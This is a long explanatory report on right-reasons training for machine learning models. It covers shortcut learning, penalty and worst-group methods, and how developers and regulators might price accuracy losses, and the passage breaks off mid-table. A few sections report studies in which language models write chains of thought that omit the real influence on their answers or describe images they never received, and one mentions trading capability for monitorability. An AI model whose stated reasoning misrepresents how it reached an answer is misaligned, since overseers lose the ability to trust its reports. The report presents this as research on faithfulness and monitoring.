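# How Labs and Regulators Should Price Small Accuracy Losses Bought by Right-Reasons Training

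## What right-reasons training is and what its accuracy cost means

Right-reasons training is a group of machine learning methods that reward a model both for giving correct answers and for relying on features or reasoning steps that people judge relevant to the task. Standard training, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), only minimises the model's average error on the training data, so the model can use any pattern that lowers that error. The right-reasons model is sometimes less accurate than the standard one. A company choosing which model to release, or a public authority deciding which to allow, then has to judge how much accuracy the better reasons are worth.

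An experiment shows how a model can be right for the wrong reasons. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained a small neural network to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. They then made a second version, Decoy MNIST, by adding a grey patch of four pixels by four to a random corner of every image. In the training images, the shade of the patch depended on the digit, so every 3 had one shade and every 7 a darker one. In the test images, the shade was random. With the patches, the network's accuracy rose from 98% to 99.6% on the training images but fell from 96% to 55% on the test images. It misclassified one 7 as a 3 because of the patch.

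The grey patch is a shortcut, or spurious feature, which is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases that nobody set up on purpose. Image classifiers that do well on cows in a meadow fail on cows at the beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

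Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, where the background is irrelevant to recognising the bird but relevant to sorting birds by habitat. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same ambiguity in medical exam questions, where a chest tube in the image may be the finding the question asks about or may give the answer away. Someone therefore has to decide what the right reasons are, and can make a bad choice. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) warns that a developer who supplies biased reasons will get a biased model.

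In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on test cases drawn from the same source as the training data. For Decoy MNIST, these would be test images whose patches still matched their digits. Most popular benchmarks work this way, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that such a test cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, because both give the right answer. The difference appears only in unusual cases, meaning cases in use where the shortcut no longer gives the right answer. If researchers can sort cases into groups beforehand, they can also report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group the model handles worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds, making four groups. A network with standard training scored 97.3% on average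 and 60.0% on its worst group.

### A penalty for relying on the wrong features

Ross and colleagues changed the loss function, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Theirs is a sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{reasons}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{size}}$$

The first term stands for right answers, the second for right reasons and the third for ordinary regularisation. Written out, they are

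$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk}, \qquad L_{\text{reasons}} = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial \log p_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}\Big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{size}} = \sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

For Decoy MNIST, $n$ runs over the training images, $k$ over the ten digits and $d$ over the 784 pixels of an image. In the right-answers term, which is standard, $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, and $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to digit $k$. The term is zero when the network gives the correct digit a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The regularisation term, also standard, keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small, which discourages needlessly complicated rules.

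The derivative in the new right-reasons term measures how much the network's output would change if pixel $d$ became slightly brighter. $A$ is the annotation mask, a table in which a person enters 1 for every pixel that should be irrelevant to image $n$ and 0 for the rest. Multiplying by $A$ leaves only the network's sensitivity to the marked pixels, which training pushes towards zero. The term does not penalize sensitivity to the digit itself. Ross and colleagues preferred this soft penalty to deleting the marked pixels because the people who fill in the mask may be imprecise.

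The weight $\lambda_1$ sets how much the right-reasons term counts relative to the right-answers term. At zero, the right-reasons term has no effect. If the weight is far too high, the right-answers term hardly counts and the network does no better than guessing. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, which made the two terms similar in size, and found that being off by a factor of ten did little harm. They advise against the usual method of trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-back validation data. If those data also contain the shortcut, a model that uses it may well score best. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, had the same problem when they compared correction methods on small image datasets, because their validation data had too few cases without the shortcut for them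 to choose settings reliably.

On Decoy MNIST, with the patches marked in every training image, Ross and colleagues' penalty raised accuracy on test images with random patches from 55% to the level of the same network on ordinary MNIST. Their other test, Iris-Cancer, combines four measurements of iris flowers with thirty measurements of breast tumours in each of 100 records, so that the flower measurements happen to identify the tumour's class. Standard training averaged 92% accuracy over 350 random splits of the data, and 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test records. After training with the penalty, accuracy was almost exactly the same with the flower measurements as without them.

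Filling in the mask need not take much work. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a version of Decoy MNIST with a patch in all four corners. The patches lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%. Feedback on 189 training images, 0.4% of the total, brought accuracy back to within 1.7 points of the original.

Results outside this kind of puzzle are more mixed. When Rieger and colleagues retested the Ross penalty, it raised accuracy on Decoy MNIST from 60.1% to 99.0% but did nothing on digits where colour was the shortcut. They also tried it on real skin photographs, where about half the benign images contain a coloured patch and none of the cancerous ones do. With the penalty, AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random cancerous image above a random benign one, fell from 0.93 to 0.86 on the full test set. It fell from 0.87 to 0.75 on the images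 without patches, where the penalty should have helped. Memory limits kept Rieger and colleagues from trying many settings, so these results may understate what the method can do. But their own penalty, which scores groups of pixels together, reached 0.94 and 0.89 on the same two tests.

A drop in ordinary accuracy can therefore have two causes. Some of it may come from losing the shortcut, which does help as long as conditions stay the same. On Decoy MNIST the patches added 1.6 points to the training score, which gives a rough idea of how much that shortcut helped. The rest comes from a badly suited method, and a better method can remove it, as it did with the skin photographs. Only the first kind of loss results from making the model rely on sound reasons. The main comparison on Decoy MNIST measures the benefit of the penalty but not this loss, because Ross and colleagues ran it on images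 whose patches carried no information.

### Three families of method

This report counts three families of methods as right-reasons training. The oldest uses penalties on marked features, such as the one above. The second protects the groups of cases where the shortcut fails, for example by training on the error of the worst group instead of the average error. It requires no marked pixels, but someone usually has to know which group each training case belongs to. Delzer and Bender test both families side by side because, they argue, researchers in separate communities have been pursuing the same goal under different names.

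The third family belongs to language models. Many of them now write out a chain of thought, the text that a model produces while working towards an answer. Developers commonly train such models by reinforcement learning: the model makes many attempts, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. The usual reward looks only at the final answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes adding a second part. A separate language model checks each sentence of the reasoning against a body of evidence, and the reward becomes

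$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{factuality}}(z_j),$$

where $z_1$ to $z_N$ are the sentences. The structure is close to that of the Ross loss, with one term for answers and one for reasons. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) likewise rewards faithfulness alongside correctness.

Grading steps requires a rule for what counts as a bad step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before, and treats everything after the first error as spoiled. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge model receives a solution cut into at most 30 steps and has to name the earliest faulty one. Some developers reward a related property, checkability. They train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can verify, or give up some capability so that a monitor can predict the model's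 behaviour from its chain of thought. What they give up is called the legibility tax in the first case and the monitorability tax in the second.

Language models can also lose accuracy this way. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), the researchers first used a judge model to give partial credit for intermediate steps, then dropped it because rewarding only the final answer gave better results. This was one team using one judge, and a poor judge would produce the same result as a real conflict between good reasoning and correct answers.

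### A good explanation is not proof of a good reason

The Ross penalty acts on the network's measured sensitivity to its input. This measurement describes the network itself, but only partially, because it holds only for small changes around each training example. Step rewards instead act on text, and a model can write a persuasive account of its reasoning that has little to do with how it reached the answer.

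Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. The models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. They often described the missing image in detail and reasoned from it, in text that Asadi and colleagues could not distinguish from reasoning about a real image. In a test from November 2026, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trick-or-Treat*, paired real chest X-rays with mismatched synthetic photographs of patients. Three frontier models reported clinically significant findings that were not in the photograph in 45–57.5% of the mismatched pairs, compared with 25–37.5% when they received only the photographs. The invented findings tended to fit the X-ray.

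Planted hints give a more direct measure. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions for 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model, so even the best model left out the real influence about one time in ten. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The exact figures deserve some caution because different automatic methods of scoring the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

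A better score under changed conditions does not prove that a model is using the right reasons either. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) studied two methods that train a model to answer questions about pictures by looking at the regions people consider important. On a test where the usual answers had changed, accuracy rose from 40.1% to 48.2% with one method and 49.1% with the other. On an ordinary test, it fell from 64.4% to 61.3% with both. But the gain was practically the same when they used irrelevant or random regions instead, because the methods worked by weakening the model's memory of common answers. A crude penalty that used no information about regions reached 48.9% on the changed test and lost only 1.8 points on the ordinary one. Anyone who had accepted the 3.1-point loss in exchange for sound reasons would have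 given up more accuracy than necessary without getting them, since at best three in ten of the correct answers rested mainly on a relevant region.

### Who sees the cost and who gets the benefit

Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, retells a hospital case that shows why trading accuracy for right reasons is awkward even when the method works. Researchers were building models to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk, and one system learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care, and the care had worked. Using the rule to decide who needs care would have been dangerous. The researchers noticed it because they could read that system's rules, and they decided against using the neural networks, although the networks were more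 accurate.

The asthma rule would have helped a model's score on an ordinary test drawn from the same records, so a model without it would probably have scored lower. The developer sees that loss as soon as the model is tested. The benefit of removing the rule goes to asthmatic patients, and it comes only if doctors later begin to act on the predictions and stop sending some of these patients straight to intensive care.

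The accuracy loss worth accepting therefore depends on how common the unusual cases are and whose costs count. The break-even share is the share of unusual cases above which the right-reasons model does less total harm than the standard one. The private price is the largest accuracy loss worth accepting when a deployer counts only its own costs, and the social price is the largest worth accepting when everyone's costs count. In the pneumonia case, the social price is likely to be higher, unless the hospital or developer has to pay for the harm to patients.

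## Theory: why accuracy falls and what a lost point is worth

Stopping a model from using a shortcut can reduce its accuracy for three reasons. The shortcut may carry information about the answer that the model cannot get from anything else. The correction may also damage useful features. Or the training data may be so limited that the model predicts better with the shortcut than without it. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) takes the first two explanations from earlier work and adds the third. The cause matters when deciding how much loss to accept, because a developer has no reason to accept a loss it can avoid.

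### Lost information

In an invented example, a question has two equally common answers. A sound feature points to the right answer in 90% of usual cases and a shortcut does so in 95%, and their errors are independent. The most accurate rule follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree, which gives 95% accuracy. A model restricted to the sound feature gets 90%. More data or a better training method would not close the five-point gap, because the sound feature lacks the information needed. If conditions change and the shortcut is right only half the time, the model that follows it drops to 50% while the restricted model stays at 90%.

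Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such a trade-off in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. They retrained the last layer of the same network many times, varying the random start and the length of training, and also used a method that pushes the copies to rely on different features. As accuracy on familiar images rose, accuracy on images from a new hospital rose at first and then fell, so the copies that did best on familiar images were not the best on new ones. Four of five other datasets, including the waterbirds, showed the same inverse pattern to some extent.

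Earlier studies mostly found that the two accuracies rose together. Teney and colleagues suspect that those studies compared too narrow a range of models, because their own trade-off disappeared when they plotted only the copies given standard training for one fixed length of time. Their result supports the advice of Ross and colleagues not to choose a model by its score on data that contain the shortcut.

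Shortcuts can also help in some classes and hurt in others. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) describes classes of photographs in which a network's core features pointed to the wrong answer and its spurious features corrected the mistake. It advises developers to check each class before removing any feature completely.

### Damaged features

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied what a penalty does when the developer knows only some of the features that cause the outcome. The remaining causes are mixed in with the shortcuts, and nobody can tell them apart beforehand. Penalizing this whole mixed group therefore weakens useful features too. If a shortcut and a useful feature always occur together, L1, a common penalty that favours models with few features, may keep the shortcut and drop the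 useful feature.

Hong and colleagues then tested this on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. They arranged the training data so that negation words predicted contradictions. Penalties stronger than 0.01 on their scale reduced the model's reliance on negation words but also made its predictions worse. On handwritten digits with colour as the shortcut, a suitable penalty removed the shortcut and improved the predictions. The results probably differed because the two shortcuts overlap to different degrees with useful features that the developer has not listed. In their synthetic tests, a penalty based on accurate estimates of each feature's causal effect succeeded where the others failed.

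A more precise method can reduce this kind of loss, as one did with the skin photographs. *GRIT* (2025) proposes removing unstable directions from a model's features before training the final predictor. Its bound on the error in new conditions has a separate term for the error added by removing too many directions. Delzer and Bender found that one correction improved results without lowering accuracy or confidence for the majority groups, whereas Group DRO, a worst-group method, lowered both.

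### Limited data

Khani and Liang's own explanation is less obvious, and they illustrate it with an example small enough to work by hand. Each case has two sound features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a shortcut $s$. The correct answer $y$ and the shortcut are

$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad s = z_1 + a z_2.$$

The sound features fully determine the answer, so the shortcut adds no information, and deleting it leaves those features intact. This rules out the other two causes. The training set is a single case with $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$.

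Many sets of weights fit one case. Khani and Liang assume that training selects the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is how gradient descent, the usual training procedure, behaves in simple models of this kind. Without the shortcut, the model puts a weight of 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on $z_2$, for a sum of squares of 4. With the shortcut, it can put a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$, for a sum of only 2. Its prediction is then

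$$z_1 + s = z_1 + (z_1 + a z_2) = 2z_1 + a z_2.$$

Both models handle $z_1$ correctly. On a new case, the model without the shortcut is wrong by $2z_2$ and the model with it is wrong by $(2-a)z_2$. Removing the shortcut therefore raises the error when $0 < a < 4$. At $a = 2$, the model with the shortcut makes no errors. At $a = 1$, its squared error is 1/4 of the other model's. At $a = 5$, its squared error is 9/4 of the other model's, so removing the shortcut lowers the error.

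The training case contains nothing about $z_2$, so it cannot determine the correct weight for $z_2$. One model uses 0 and the other uses $a$, and which is closer to the correct weight depends on something the data do not show. Khani and Liang prove that even when the training data are balanced, so that the shortcut and the answer are statistically independent, removing the shortcut can help on one set of test cases and hurt on another.

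Removing the shortcut can also help some people and hurt others. Suppose there are three sound features whose correct weights are 2, 2 and 2, and the shortcut depends on them with weights 1, 2 and −2. The model with the shortcut gives the second feature exactly the right weight and the third a badly wrong one. Removing the shortcut therefore hurts groups whose cases differ mainly in the second feature and helps those whose cases differ mainly in the third.

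Khani and Liang found similar effects in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to tell whether a person was wearing lipstick, and the shortcut was whether they wore earrings. With 1,000 labelled photographs, removing the shortcut lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. It raised accuracy from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings but no lipstick, and lowered it from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both. In a similar experiment with pairs of digits, the accuracy gap between the models with and without the shortcut shrank as the training set grew.

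### Avoiding the loss

Their remedy uses unlabelled data, which are usually cheap. The model with the shortcut first labels many new cases. A second model, without access to the shortcut, then trains on these labels together with the original ones. In the small example, an unlabelled case with $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 1$ has $s = a$, and the first model labels it $a$. The second model can now learn the weights 2 and $a$. It makes the same predictions as the first without using $s$, so it keeps working if the shortcut later changes or disappears, but it also copies the first model's bad guess when $a$ is 5.

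On the celebrity photographs, with 50,000 unlabelled examples, this brought accuracy back to 83.2%, so about 0.7 of the lost point was avoidable. When the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it stayed correct whatever the value of the earrings feature, the original model scored 66.7%, while the new one still scored 83.2%. The method recovered less on toxic-comment detection, where accuracy was 90.1% with the shortcut, 89.0% without it and 89.6% with the method applied. Some of the labels in that task were biased against particular groups, and a model that ignores the group cannot reproduce those labels.

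An accuracy loss is a necessary result of right-reasons training only if no available method avoids it, and the list of methods is growing. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) notes that existing corrections often lower in-distribution performance, and explores generative classifiers, which don't need labels for the shortcut. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) describes a method that keeps the unstable features but relearns how to use them in each new setting, using a stable model's predictions in place of labels. This works only under certain conditions, but when it does, a deployer can benefit from the shortcut without trusting it blindly.

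Other methods lose less accuracy but need more computing. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, trained a small language model to solve polynomial equations and rewarded only its final answers. They varied the limit on the length of its reasoning during training, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy on the kind of problem used in training peaked at a limit of 256 tokens and then slipped slightly. Accuracy on a different kind of problem, arithmetic with mixed operations, kept rising with longer limits. With short limits, the model had learned to give answers with little intermediate reasoning. Nobody graded the reasoning, so this was not right-reasons training, but it shows that a developer who picks the limit with the best accuracy on familiar problems can miss gains on other kinds.

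Some losses may also be avoidable in principle but not in practice. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct problems in which the data identify the stable feature and an exhaustive search would find it. They show that no fast algorithm can find it if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. A developer facing such a problem would have to treat the loss as unavoidable, at least until someone finds a better method or shows that the assumption is false.

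### The case against a trade-off

Some researchers doubt that sound models need to be less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a "myth" that models must give up accuracy to be interpretable, meaning that a person can follow how they work. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that needs more than 130 inputs. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team found errors in the data because they could read the models, and correcting those errors improved accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did.

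Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives a mathematical reason why simple models can be about as accurate as complex ones. When outcomes are noisy, as with crime, illness or manhole fires, many different models fit the data about equally well. If this set of good models is large enough, it probably contains a simple one. The argument is weaker when the input determines the answer, as with a photograph of a chair, and Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate in vision and language.

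An interpretable model can have the wrong reasons, as the pneumonia model did with its dangerous asthma rule. But the argument about many good models still partly applies. If hundreds of models tie on the ordinary test, some may avoid the shortcut, and choosing one of those loses no accuracy. The argument fails when the shortcut holds information that no other feature has, because every model without it then scores lower. Rudin's position is therefore best treated as a demand for evidence. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. A developer who says that sound reasons lower accuracy by two points should likewise have looked for a model that has them and loses less accuracy.

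### The break-even share

Suppose that the developer has looked and some loss remains. Let $e_0$ be the standard model's errors per 100 usual cases and $e_1$ its errors per 100 unusual ones. The right-reasons model makes $L$ more errors per 100 usual cases and $G$ fewer per 100 unusual cases. Let $q$ be the share of unusual cases, and let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the costs of an error in a usual and an unusual case. The expected harm per 100 cases is

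$$H_{\text{standard}} = (1-q)\,c_0 e_0 + q\,c_1 e_1,$$

$$H_{\text{right reasons}} = (1-q)\,c_0 (e_0 + L) + q\,c_1 (e_1 - G).$$

When one is subtracted from the other, the original error rates cancel. The right-reasons model does less harm when

$$q\,c_1 G > (1-q)\,c_0 L, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > q^* = \frac{c_0 L}{c_0 L + c_1 G}.$$

The threshold $q^*$ is the break-even share. The same inequality gives the largest loss worth accepting for a known share of unusual cases:

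$$L_{\max} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{c_1}{c_0}\cdot G.$$

Suppose right-reasons training lowers accuracy from 95% to 94% on usual cases and raises it from 60% to 85% on unusual ones, so $L$ is 1 and $G$ is 25. If all errors are equally bad, the break-even share of unusual cases is 1/26, or 3.8%. If an error in an unusual case is five times as bad, the share falls to 1/126, or 0.8%. Controlled experiments show that real values of $L$ and $G$ vary widely between tasks.

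The results are less favourable for the celebrity photographs, where earrings pointed to the wrong answer about lipstick in 32.2% of cases. Averaged over the groups, removing the shortcut raised accuracy by 7.7 points on these misleading photographs and lowered it by 5.1 points on the rest. If all errors are equally serious, removal breaks even when misleading photographs make up 40% of the total, so it was not worthwhile here. With the unlabelled data, the loss falls to 3.8 points and the gain to 7.3, and the break-even share drops to 34%. That is still slightly above the actual share, but removal would be worthwhile if errors on misleading photographs were only about a tenth more serious than errors on the rest.

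### Private and social price

People who count different harms get different answers from the formula. Suppose that in the invented example an unusual error does five times the harm of a usual one, and that the deployer bears all the harm from usual errors but only a tenth of the harm from unusual ones. An unusual error then harms the deployer half as much as a usual one, and the deployer's break-even share is 1/13.5, or 7.4%.

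| Whose costs count | Cost of an unusual error relative to a usual one | Break-even share | Largest loss worth accepting if 2% of cases are unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, all errors equally costly | 1 | 3.8% | 0.5 points |
| Everyone's, unusual errors costlier | 5 | 0.8% | 2.6 points |
| The deployer's, bearing a tenth of the harm from unusual errors | 0.5 | 7.4% | 0.3 points |

If between 0.8% and 7.4% of cases are unusual, the right-reasons model reduces total harm but costs the deployer money. In 100,000 cases, of which 2% are unusual, it makes 980 more errors on the usual cases and 500 fewer on the unusual ones. If each usual error counts as one unit of harm and each unusual error as five, society avoids 2,500 units and incurs 980. The deployer saves 250 but loses 980. Overall accuracy also falls, from 94.3% to 93.8%, so the standard model would score higher even on an ordinary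 test with a realistic share of unusual cases.

The disagreement arises because the deployer bears different shares of the two kinds of harm. A deployer that bore a tenth of the harm from every error, usual or unusual, would have the same break-even share as society. It might still refuse to develop the better model. A development cost of 500 units, for example, is less than society's gain of 1,520 units over the 100,000 cases but more than the deployer's gain of 152.

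Deployers often don't bear the harm from unusual errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and many of the possible harms fall on third parties. Errors from a failed shortcut can have all of these features. For example, if a hospital sends an asthmatic patient home, the patient may never learn that a model ranked the case as low risk.

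Liability law can move part of the cost back to the deployer. The EU has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French technology publication ActuIA, reports that member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law, and that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will then be liable for injuries to people even if it was not at fault, but not for lost money. In the invented example, full liability for the harm would lower the deployer's break-even share from 7.4% to 0.8%. For a product whose errors only lose people money, the share would stay at 7.4% under the directive.

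Liability does not always change what a company builds. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI system and the firms that build products on it. Making the provider liable raises safety investment directly but can lower it indirectly. In one case the provider passes the cost on through higher fees, and safety investment stays the same. For liability to change what gets built, the party that pays for the harm must be able to pay less by choosing the safer model.

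### Uncertain shares and simultaneous errors

Nobody knows $q$ exactly before deployment, and measurements from hospitals and other settings suggest how far it can vary. A decision-maker who cares only about average harm needs only the average value of $q$, because harm rises in proportion to it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that 0.5% of cases will be unusual and a 10% chance that 20% will be, perhaps because a hospital replaces its scanners. The most likely value is below the 0.8% threshold, but the average is 2.45%, so a developer who plans for the most likely conditions would choose the wrong model.

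Past data are only limited evidence that unusual cases are rare. A developer who checks 300 randomly chosen cases and finds none unusual can conclude, with 95% confidence, that unusual cases make up no more than about 1% of the total. Lowering that limit to 0.8% takes about 375 randomly chosen cases, again with none unusual. Either result applies only to the period in which the cases arose.

Errors from a shortcut may also arrive all at once. Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases a year, with a 2% chance each year of a change that makes every case unusual. In a normal year, the standard model in the invented example makes 5,000 errors and the right-reasons model makes 6,000. In a year with the change, they make 40,000 and 15,000. The standard model still has the lower average, with 5,700 errors a year compared with 6,180. But a health service that can find and correct 20,000 errors a year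 could cope with the right-reasons model's worst year and not with the standard model's. The simple formula counts the extra 480 errors a year but leaves out the value of protection against that worst year. One way to include it is to set $c_1$ higher when errors would arrive together.

Buying from several suppliers may protect less than it seems to. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that similar models tend to perform similarly on each question. The study looked at test questions rather than failures in use, but models trained on similar data could plausibly share shortcuts too.

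### What a test can detect

So far the example has treated $L$ as known. In practice it comes from a test, and a one-point loss is small compared with the noise in most tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from all the questions that someone could have asked. If each model answers its own 1,000 independent questions, the standard error of the difference between 95% and 94% is

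$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{1000} + \frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{1000}} \approx 0.010,$$

or about one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval is roughly the measured difference plus or minus two points. A measured loss of one point is therefore compatible with a loss of three points and with a gain of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point loss, each model would need to answer about 8,200 questions.

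Giving both models the same questions reduces the noise in the comparison, because some questions are easy or hard for both. Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference is then about the same as that of one model's score. For 1,000 questions and 95% accuracy this is 0.7 points, so a one-point loss could still be due to chance. About 3,700 questions would be enough to detect it. The number of questions needed is proportional to the inverse square of the difference. In Miller's example, detecting three points takes 969 questions, so detecting one point would take nine times as many.

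These figures assume that the questions are independent and that the grading is reliable. When Miller allowed for questions that share a reading passage, the standard error on one benchmark tripled. Several scans from one patient would raise the same problem. Grading by another language model adds more error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that in applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small because they ignored the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions. When *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of language models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

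The gain on unusual cases is larger but is often estimated from far fewer cases. With 50 unusual cases per model, the 25-point gain in the invented example has a confidence interval from about 8 to 42 points. At equal costs, and with $L$ fixed at 1, the break-even share could then range from 2.3% to 11%. Delzer and Bender, whose validation data had few unusual cases, found that validation scores consistently overstated the corrected models' performance on the final test.

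A one-point accuracy loss on 1,000 test cases could be noise, so a developer cannot reject right-reasons training because of it. But a loss that is not statistically significant could still be real, so the developer cannot claim that the training left accuracy unchanged. Medical regulators deal with a similar problem by setting a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they will accept, before the test.

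### When the right price is zero

In some settings no loss is worth accepting. If a factory camera always photographs the same product under the same light, $q$ is close to zero and the shortcut is a useful feature. If an app sorts holiday photographs, a mistake in an unusual case wastes a few seconds, and marking irrelevant pixels would probably cost more than it saves. Where the two accuracies rise together, as earlier studies often found when conditions changed only mildly, the most accurate model is also the most robust, so no trade-off is needed.

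A less demanding safeguard, such as a system that abstains and passes doubtful cases to a person, can also reduce the accuracy loss worth accepting for right-reasons training. In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, 2% are unusual, and an error on an unusual case does five times as much harm as an error on a usual one. The standard model does 8,900 units of harm and the right-reasons model 7,380. Suppose a detector refers 80% of the unusual cases and 1% of the usual ones to a person, who always gets them right, and each referral counts as 0.2 units of harm. The standard model with this detector does about 6,170 units of harm, including the harm from referrals. Because so few unusual cases now reach the model, the largest loss worth accepting for right-reasons training falls from 2.6 points to 0.5, and it would be zero with a perfect detector.

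In this example, abstaining beats right-reasons training only if the detector catches more than about 46% of the unusual cases. A detector based on the standard model's confidence may catch fewer, because a model that has learned to rely on a shortcut can be just as confident when the shortcut is wrong. A separate check, such as an alert when images come from a new scanner, avoids this problem but only catches changes that someone thought to look for.

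## Controlled experiments on image and text classifiers

The break-even formula requires two measurements: the accuracy a model loses on usual cases and the accuracy it gains on unusual ones. Experiments on image and text classifiers can supply both, because researchers plant a shortcut or choose a known one, and test the model where that shortcut fails. In the best-known experiments, from 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to perform well on their worst group instead of on average. On text, newer methods have since gained more accuracy on unusual cases while losing less on usual ones.

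### Training on the worst group

The method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), first sorts the training cases into groups, each of which combines a correct answer with a value of the suspected shortcut. In Waterbirds, the smallest of the four groups is waterbirds on land, with 56 of 4,795 training images. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the shortcut is gender. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is a negation word such as "never". In the smallest of the six groups, with 1,521 of 206,175 pairs, the second sentence contains a negation and still follows from the first.

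Instead of the average loss over all cases, group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta).$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training cases in group $g$, and $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on case $i$ of a network with weights $\theta$. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step, it raises the weights of groups with high losses and updates the network on the weighted total of the group losses. A pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than usual. The network needs the group labels only during training.

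The method largely failed with ordinary settings. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but on CelebA it matched standard training at 41.1%, and on MultiNLI it gained less than a point. Large networks can memorise their training data, including the rare cases. Once the training loss is close to zero in every group, the method has little left to improve, even though the network still does badly on new cases from the rare groups.

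Sagawa and colleagues fixed this with much stronger regularisation. They raised the penalty on large weights from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA, so that the network could no longer fit every training image. The two methods then misclassified different training images. With the stronger penalty on Waterbirds, standard training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Stronger penalties did not help on MultiNLI, but stopping training after 3 passes through the data instead of 20 did.

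### Break-even shares from the 2019 results

The table compares standard training with group DRO regularised by a strong penalty for the two image tasks and by early stopping for the text task. All accuracies are from test data.

| Data | Standard training, average / worst group | Group DRO, average / worst group | Average loss | Worst-group gain | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
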